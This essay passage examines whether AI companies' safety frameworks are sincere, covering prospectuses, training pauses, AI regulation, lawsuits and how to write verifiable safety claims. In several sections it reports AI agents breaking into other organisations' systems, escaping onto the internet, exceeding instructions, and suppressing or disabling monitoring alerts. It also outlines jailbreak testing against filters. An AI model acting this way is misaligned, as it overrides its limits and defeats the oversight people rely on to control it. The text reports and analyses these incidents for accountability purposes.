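Not every investor will pay extra for caution, either. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that this could lead some investors to put a lower value on the shares.

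### What Anthropic told investors

Before Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026, it had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to possible investors. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading statements in a prospectus, so it has to be more careful there than in an essay.

Anthropic's prospectus presents safety partly as an asset. In a draft seen by Wang and Soni (2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*), the company predicts that "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. In the version published on 26 October, the founders call Anthropic "deeply values-driven" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports 42 uses of "Company Purpose",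 the prospectus's term for developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and notes that Anthropic also tells investors it cannot assure them it will achieve that purpose.

But the prospectus also presents safety as a risk. Anthropic calls its safety work "resource-intensive", says the financial return is uncertain, and warns that precautions could make it slower than competitors and reduce its revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights another warning, that failing to manage AI risks could damage the brand and the business. Even an accident at another company could bring a public backlash and new regulation that hurt Anthropic.

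The risk factors section of Anthropic's IPO filing fills 93 of the 335 pages, or 28%, about twice the share in the prospectus of SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI. The length is weak evidence that Anthropic is using danger to promote itself. In the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a specialist in share sales at the University of Florida, said that companies going public commonly list a great many risks. Warning investors about a danger also helps protect a company if they later sue.

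In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, apparently to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect frightening investors to raise its share price, which counts against the idea that its warnings are aimed at investors. The warnings might still impress customers or politicians.

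His reading also weakens the case that safety claims attract investors. If Anthropic had good evidence that investors pay extra for caution, it had strong reason to present it. Instead it predicted that the market would reward safety and admitted that the returns were unclear. The draft also did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, but one week is too little to establish the usual share.

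### Whether self-regulation keeps regulators away

Sacks and Vallor have nearly opposite views about regulation. The critics in the BBC article argue that frightening people helps companies persuade governments not to intervene, because only the companies seem able to handle the danger. Sacks argues that Anthropic frightens people in order to get regulation, because a large company can afford compliance costs that a small rival can't. In October 2025 he called this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he ridiculed a proposed body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.

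Both could be partly right if a company wants a mild law that keeps out a stricter one. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026 and gives some support to this. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language about state rules.

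Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments and tests, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on using AI to build more capable AI. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's training or release, and states could go further than the federal law. thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

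If Anthropic lobbied hard for that law, it would be hard to argue that its framework exists to keep regulators away. But an essay is easy to publish, and the leaked bill is better evidence of what the company privately asked for, at least until October. Anthropic's next draft would therefore be more informative than the essay or the leaked bill.

To show that frameworks have kept regulators away, critics would also need an example of a government that held back from regulating because it trusted them. The US administration's preference for self-policing is not a clear example. Sacks thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger and opposed heavy regulation anyway, so trust in the company's framework can hardly explain his position. Lawmakers elsewhere have based legislation on companies' frameworks, although a company might well welcome a law that requires only what it already does.

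Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei means what he says, the public can't rely on him to restrain his company, because his moral concerns conflict with its interests. Karpf points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Delaying the sale would have been expensive, but it is less clear that it would have made any model safer.

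### Why cost helps to separate the explanations

A careful company and one that only wants to look careful will publish many of the same statements. Their actions are more likely to differ when precautions are expensive, because the second company has no reason to spend more on them than the publicity is worth.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company follows its risk ratings or only advertises them. In this invented example, a company guided by its ratings would delay a product 60% of the time and a company that only advertises would do so 20% of the time. A delay is then three times as likely from the first company as from the second, so the reader should now put the chance that the company follows its ratings at 75%:

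*0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75*

The same calculation works for other events. All the percentages below are invented too:

| What happens | Chance if the company follows its ratings | Chance if it only advertises | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| It delays a product without outside pressure | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| It does not delay | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| It issues a statement about the importance of safety | 95% | 90% | 51% |
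| It pauses after its model breaks into another company | 95% | 80% | 54% |

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published a statement titled "People must remain in control of the future", which asked every leading company to commit to giving up superintelligence rather than losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contained no threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so OpenAI gave up very little by publishing it. The statement is weak evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety because almost any company would issue it.

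A pause after a break-in is also weak evidence that a company cares about safety, because even a company that didn't care would have to fix a security failure that could bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

A company that only wants to advertise its caution has no reason to delay a model in secret, so a delay mentioned only where the law requires disclosure is better evidence of real caution than one announced in an essay.

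Real companies don't fit neatly into two types. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice, for reasons that aren't obvious to outsiders. The calculation still helps in deciding which acts deserve attention.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the pause with Meta, which was speeding up at the same time. OpenAI said higher security standards had caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's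 *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents and to early evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. At that threshold, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development. The break-in alone would have given OpenAI good reason to secure its systems, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how much the rating mattered.

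The monitoring rules are a better test, because the possible Critical rating seems to have changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI already required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as an earlier one called Sol. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have Critical abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. But the estimate comes from OpenAI, and other organisations have confirmed the break-in much more fully than the pause.

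OpenAI's September halt, after another model reached the internet, was broader, but an incident had forced it too.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company would not release the model in October as planned. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

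OpenAI gave up a launch, which could easily cost more than two weeks of training. Outsiders can also see that OpenAI didn't release the model, although they can't see whether it would otherwise have been ready.

However, a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Few businesses would want an assistant that might break into someone else's computers, especially after the Hugging Face incident, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. OpenAI's public explanation refers to its safety standards in general, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI stopped the release because of a threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

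### Anthropic's postponed training

Anthropic also stopped some work after its own models broke into other organisations' systems. In August it announced that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps probably slowed its research, but Anthropic is again the main source, and it took them in response to an incident.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called the decision proactive and denied that any incident had caused it.

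*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models, and *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* (UA.News) adds that it delayed the full internal use of one such model to allow more testing.

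A six-week delay could matter because, Amodei argues, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be half of it. The loss may be smaller than that because research continues on a smaller scale. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, so the delay will affect future products more than current sales. Moving employees to safety work might set Anthropic back more than the delay itself, since they can't build new models while doing it.

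It isn't clear that the framework required the postponement. Anthropic had told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, but Amodei presents the postponement as a voluntary step towards a higher standard.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. That is a serious weakness in the company's claim, but the article also cites the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus, among the risks to investors, that it had recently delayed pretraining for more than a month to protect its weights. The company could get into trouble for inventing such a delay, and it was admitting a possible disadvantage to investors.

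The earlier disclosure also makes it unlikely that Anthropic postponed the training just to produce a headline in November, and it casts some doubt on whether a rumour forced the decision. Nolan mentions an unconfirmed rumour in late November that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some experts dismissed the rumour, and by then the company had been delaying the training for at least a month.

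Amodei may still have chosen when to publicise the delay. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe lab, and on the day of the debut more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters. A company under such pressure gains more from announcing a delay, so the announcement is weaker evidence of its motives than the decision to delay.

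The postponement is probably the best evidence among the two companies' costly acts that safety is more than marketing, because no known incident forced it and Anthropic first disclosed it in a legal document. The six METR evaluators who have worked inside Anthropic since October could make that evidence much stronger by confirming the original date and that Anthropic has actually delayed training.

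### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% at $106.45 after the announcement, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI. Earlier in the day they were up 8% at $99, according to a Financial Times report cited by HuffPost Greece.

The rise in Anthropic's share price does not by itself show that investors rewarded the company for being careful. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of the same day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors who read the prospectus had also known for five weeks that there was a delay, though not all the details. Some may have bought because they expected fewer accidents, and others because the delay was shorter than they had feared. A fair test would compare many days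 with safety announcements to similar days without them, but Anthropic had been a public company for only eleven days.

If investors do reward delays, the next delay will be weaker evidence of sincerity because it will cost the company less. In the invented example, if a company that treats safety only as advertising would delay 50% of the time instead of 20%, a delay would raise the probability of sincerity from 50% to only about 55%. Amodei would welcome investors rewarding delays, because he wants market pressure to push every company towards safer practices, whatever its motives. But investors and customers can respond only to what they hear about, and they could not have penalised Anthropic for the gap in its biological weapons filters until the company disclosed it.

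## What laws and governments require of the frameworks

Customers and investors can react only to what a company discloses, but a government can order it to disclose more, or to keep its promises. No law in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get its risk tiers, or the framework behind them, approved before it releases a model, so critics are right that no government there has approved the ratings.

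Several laws refer to safety frameworks, but their requirements differ widely. A law can make a company publish a framework, follow the one it published, have an outsider audit it, or get its content approved. A company that has only had to publish its framework can truthfully say that the law requires the document, even though no official has judged its quality.

| Duty | Where it applies | What it leaves to the company |
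|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the company gives the framework to regulators and publishes a summary where necessary | Most of the content |
| Follow it | SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Code for companies that sign it | How firm the promises are |
| Have it audited | Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. The Code requires some outside testing of models, which is narrower. California's AB 1405 concerns the conduct of auditors | Under most of these laws, whether to hire an auditor at all |
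| Get its content approved | None of these. California's SB 813 proposed optional certification by private bodies, and the European Commission can step in after a release | The thresholds, the tiers and the decision to release |

### What Europe requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test the models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which requires signatories to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

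METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample document for a hypothetical company, marked to show which clauses come from the Code and which from California's law. A company has to analyse cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation every time, so it can't leave out a danger because it finds the threshold hard to write, as Anthropic did with cyberattacks in its policy. It must define tiers for each danger, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and estimate when they will. It must also repeat the full assessment of its most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions, and give outside evaluators access unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed.

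The Code calls for measurable tiers but does not set their thresholds, so METR had to make up its own cyber tier. A model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. That is far easier to check than most companies' wording, but the Code does not require companies to set the threshold at eight hours rather than eighty.

METR designed its example framework to meet the European and Californian requirements, yet writes that it does not believe the framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels". METR is an experienced evaluator, so its judgment suggests that compliance alone is weak evidence of safety.

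The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

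These powers come closer to government approval than anything in American law, but a company still doesn't need permission before it releases a model. The Commission formally judged the Code adequate in August 2025. That decision endorsed the rules for writing frameworks, not OpenAI's definition of High or Google's Critical Capability Levels.

### What American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have been useful in 2025, when xAI and Google weakened their frameworks without clear explanations.

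The law also bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In a reply reproduced by thezvi, Dario Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one that passed.

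New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also sets up a state office to oversee developers, which could in time build more expertise than an attorney general with many other duties.

Under Illinois's SB 315, independent audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks begin in 2028. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks lack such a check. An audit of this kind can show that a company skipped a test, but it may not be able to show that the test was poor or the threshold too high.

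A California bill, SB 813, would in its 2025 form have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers could then have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. This would have been the nearest thing to approval of a framework's content, but applying would have been voluntary and a private body would have made the judgement. Another California bill, AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct. That could help with conflicts of interest like Accenture's, though the bill would not have required any developer to hire an auditor.

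### Vague promises are safer to make

A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer of them and to word them loosely. If it promises to withdraw a model whenever more than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed, and keeps selling the model after testers succeed 2% of the time, it has plainly broken its promise. If it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, it could argue that it had complied despite the same test results.

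Each precise promise adds to the risk. If a company made twenty of them and had an independent 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year, it would have a 64% chance of breaking at least one. The fine would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, but an official finding that it had broken its safety framework could be much more damaging, so a lawyer reviewing the draft would probably recommend changing "will" to "may".

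Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of SB 53. They also conclude that today's frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own risk management than to holding them to account, partly because discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify. This vague wording can't all be a response to the law, since many of the frameworks were drafted before it took effect, but the law does little to remove it.

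SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover, but the wording of the requirement is weak. As quoted in METR's document, the law requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. A company can describe its approach to a danger without promising that it will ever refuse to release a model.

The European rules are somewhat better protected against this, because the Code calls for measurable tiers and the Commission can judge the result against the Act as well as the company's own text. How much this helps will depend on how often the Commission is willing to tell a company that its tiers are too vague.

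### A second framework for the law

A company can also limit its legal exposure by keeping its ambitious promises in one document and its legal obligations in another. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, written for laws such as SB 53, in addition to its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of being the first company to create a weaker alternative like this. He says the compliance document has no binding provisions on internal deployment, which is a company's own use of its models, often before release.

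This omission matters if he is right, because the July break-in at Hugging Face involved models that OpenAI was still testing. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 does require frameworks to cover internal deployment. Both claims can be true, because a company may describe how it handles internal risks without setting a rule that it could break.

thezvi reports that Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. He has a reasonable case. If every sentence of the Responsible Scaling Policy carried a possible fine, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to remove the experimental commitments, and the public would lose a more informative document. But a reader who hears that the law now obliges Anthropic to follow its safety framework could easily think of the wrong one. The famous policy may remain voluntary, while the enforceable document promises less.

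OpenAI seems to have a similar arrangement. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework describes the Code's category of cyber offence in nearly the same words as METR's example, so OpenAI probably wrote the framework with regulators in mind.

The first document is still partly subject to the law when there is a second, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them.

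### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Whether a company has broken its published framework can depend heavily on wording, as the best-known allegation of this kind shows. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53. It said that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment in a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

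OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had both High cyber ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think this model had shown the latter. It told Fortune it was confident that it complied with the law.

No ruling or fine over the release is publicly known, so the allegation remains unresolved. OpenAI may have described its original intention accurately, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it when a product was ready, and stood to lose from a stricter reading. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever drafted it. If they treated frameworks the same way, companies would have a reason to write them more precisely, but no court is known to have decided whether this approach applies under SB 53.

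### Federal law and the White House Accord

Congress could make much of this irrelevant by overriding state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

The idea returned in 2026 with proposals to combine federal safety rules with limits on what states may do. According to thezvi, Anthropic's leaked draft was a variation on one of these proposals, the Frontier Act. He thought the draft was stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Calvin objected that some of its language seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments. Amodei conceded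 that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

Congress had not passed such an override when the draft leaked in October, so the state laws remained in force. The effect of a federal law on oversight would depend on whether its duties were stronger than the state duties they replaced. It would not necessarily weaken oversight, since one well-staffed national regulator could do more than several state offices.

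The federal government did obtain a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that never hired the auditor would face embarrassment at most. The Accord does not approve any company's framework or tiers, although a company could easily present its signature as government endorsement.

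### When a safety claim becomes deceptive

Much older laws against deceiving the public also apply to AI companies. The main federal one, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere would matter much less in such a case than it does to their critics.

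The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, which could be a problem for some risk assessments. METR accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research based on evidence that appeared after the model's release. Under the FTC's rule, that later evidence would not have made up for the lack of a reasonable basis when Anthropic made the claim.

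The rule might not cover such a report. A risk assessment written for specialists is not an ordinary advertisement, and the FTC might struggle to show that it influenced anyone's purchase. The agency would have to prove much of what critics mean when they call safety claims marketing, and there is little evidence that these claims win customers.

Vague wording also helps the company here, because courts tend to treat general boasts as sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on. A company might therefore avoid liability for claiming to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Claiming that its filters check every conversation would be much riskier, because that could be proved false from records.

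An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation is not an accusation that a company broke the law.

### The states' suits over ChatGPT

On 14 October, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana filed separate suits against OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and harmed children (Associated Press, *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children*, 2026; Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*). The states want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims.

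Florida had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including four alleging deceptive and unfair trade practices and one alleging fraudulent misrepresentation.

These suits mostly concern the everyday harms that Khlaaf says the companies' frameworks neglect. A court could find that OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT without considering whether the model's biological or cyber rating was justified. Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Those demands are closer to what the frameworks cover.

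OpenAI says it has introduced parental controls and age-specific protections, and that it will keep improving them. The states still have to prove what OpenAI claimed, that the claims were misleading, and whatever else each state's law requires.

### California's case against OpenAI

The lawsuit most directly relevant to safety frameworks is the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", though the complaint's introduction doesn't specify which ones.

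California is suing OpenAI on two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance. Neither is a direct claim under SB 53. For the first, the state can argue that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. For the second, it argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

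California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that summary of the report is fair, the finding weakens any safety argument that depends on monitors catching a misbehaving model.

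A state can demand information that an invited evaluator has to negotiate for. Even so, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson adds that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That might help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than its rivals', but it would not excuse a misleading statement about the testing.

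California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum fine for a single breach of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people who saw them. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. Either could matter much more than the penalties. No court has ruled on any of this.

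### Warnings as evidence

California says that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and therefore knew the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November with Public Citizen and two other campaign groups, goes further. It names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants, and LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes its aim as halting further development.

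Much of the complaint's introduction consists of the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs treat these statements as real warnings rather than hype, writing that the companies "are not wrong" about the danger and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

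Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs such as the campaigners generally have to show under the Unfair Competition Law that they lost money or property because of the practice. They would also have to persuade a judge that developing the models is unlawful or unfair, and a company's fear of its own product does not prove that.

If such arguments succeed, a plaintiff could present even a precautionary risk rating as proof that OpenAI knew its model was dangerous. That might push companies to take better precautions after assigning a high tier, but it might also make them slower to assign one or to publish the doubts that led to it.

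## What a verifiable safety claim would need

Nobody can hold a company to a safety claim unless some possible finding would show the claim to be false. A typical claim is "Our safeguards reliably block help with biological weapons." If a tester got a dangerous answer out of the model, the company could reply that the claim covered only ordinary users, that the answer didn't count as help, or that one failure doesn't make a safeguard unreliable.

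### Rewriting the claim

To make a verifiable safety claim, a company has to name the model, the version and the products it covers. "Our safeguards" could mean the filters on a consumer app but not those on the version sold to businesses, and the company can change either overnight. The company also has to say whether the filters run for every user, since Anthropic's filters were off for about 50,000 contract workers for almost a year.

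A safety claim about "help with biological weapons" needs a set of test questions and a rule, written in advance, for what counts as a dangerous answer. The filter's designers shouldn't write the questions, because they will tend to think of ones they have already prepared for.

The company also has to describe the attackers. A student who types one blunt question is much easier to stop than a biologist who has practised jailbreaking and has a week to spare.

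Finally, the claim has to replace "reliably" with a number. A failure rate per attacker is more informative than a rate per request, because an attacker can try many times. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each request, an attacker who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

With these changes, an invented company might write:

> Fewer than 1% of attackers can get a dangerous answer from Model X, version 4.2, through any product we sell. An attacker here is a trained biologist who has practised jailbreaking and spends up to 40 hours on the attempt. A government laboratory wrote the questions and the marking rules, chose the testers and ran the trials. This claim expires on 30 June, or as soon as we change the model or its filters. If anyone shows that the rate is higher, we will withdraw Model X from public use within two days.

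This version is less impressive than the original claim, but another laboratory could show that it is false. Five successes in 100 attempts would be enough to reject it, since a true rate of 1% would produce that many only about once in 300 such tests. A single success would not be enough, because the claim allows for a few.

A model that refused every biology question would also satisfy the claim, so the company should publish how often its filters block legitimate research. If that rate is high, customers will press for looser filters, and the results from testing the original filters won't apply to the looser ones.

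### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the laboratory runs *n* independent trials and no attacker succeeds. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

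| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | About one in a million |

The company therefore needs about 300 clean trials to support "below 1%". If one attacker succeeds, it needs about 475 trials in all to support the same limit. It can't fix the weakness and count the other 299 trials as clean, because those trials didn't test the repaired system.

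The company also has to set the number of trials in advance and report every test. A filter with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. If the company ran twenty such tests, it would have a 63% chance of at least one with no failures, and it could publish only that one.

The trials must also be independent. Three hundred testers who all learned jailbreaking from the same guide would try much the same tricks, so they might provide only as much evidence as thirty independent testers. That would raise the upper limit to about 10%.

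Companies may object to the cost. Three hundred attempts of 40 hours each take 12,000 hours, or $1.8 million at an assumed $150 an hour. Anthropic could easily afford this, though a start-up might not. Time is a bigger problem. With thirty testers working at once and a new group each week, the test would take ten weeks, whereas SecureBio got four working days with Astra. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so a new version could be released before a ten-week test of the old one was finished.

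A company with little time could make a weaker claim. The same thirty testers could run sixty trials in two weeks, and if all were clean, the results would support "below 5%". That claim is less reassuring, but it has evidence behind it.

No company can find three million skilled attackers. Software could make three million attempts, but the attempts would probably repeat a limited number of methods, so they would not be independent. A claim of "one in a million" therefore needs other evidence, such as proof that several safeguards fail for unrelated reasons.

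### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three assumes that future attackers will behave like the testers. But real attackers learn from each refusal, read what others have published and concentrate on whatever seems to work.

Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past the filter. A test of 300 random phrasings would have only a 0.03% chance of including it. But once somebody finds it and posts it online, it works for everyone who reads the post, and the failure rate can go from almost nothing to almost 100% without the company changing anything. A claim of "below 1%" is therefore optimistic even after 300 clean trials.

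More trials would help only a little. The company would do better to keep paying people to look for new jailbreaks after release, and to promise to close any published one within a stated number of hours. It should also withdraw the old claim once anyone discovers a new jailbreak method, even if the claim's expiry date is months away.

### From one claim to a safety case

A low failure rate would still not show that Model X is safe enough to release. Attackers might get what they need from answers that look harmless, and the company would also need to decide how much risk is acceptable, as it would when setting an expected-harm threshold.

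A safety case connects these pieces by breaking the main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A good one also lists defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the argument if they turned out to be justified. Part of the case for Model X might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The filters run on every conversation | Server records | One group of users has an exemption that the records leave out |
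| Fewer than 1% of attackers get past them | 300 clean trials | Real attackers know a method that the testers did not |
| The answers that get through are of little use | Ratings by biologists | One answer may be all that a trained team lacks |
| The company would notice a serious attempt | Drills with hired attackers | An attacker spreads the work over many accounts |

The layout makes it easier to see what depends on what. If some users have no filter, for example, the 300 clean trials are irrelevant to them.

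A defeater can stay open without ruining a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example about AI agents in a workplace. One open defeater in the example is that employees who keep using the agents may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, and more evidence would not resolve this. The paper treats most open defeaters as signs of where a case needs more work. A safety case with no open defeaters probably deserves less trust.

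*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and the owners of high-rise buildings now use them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

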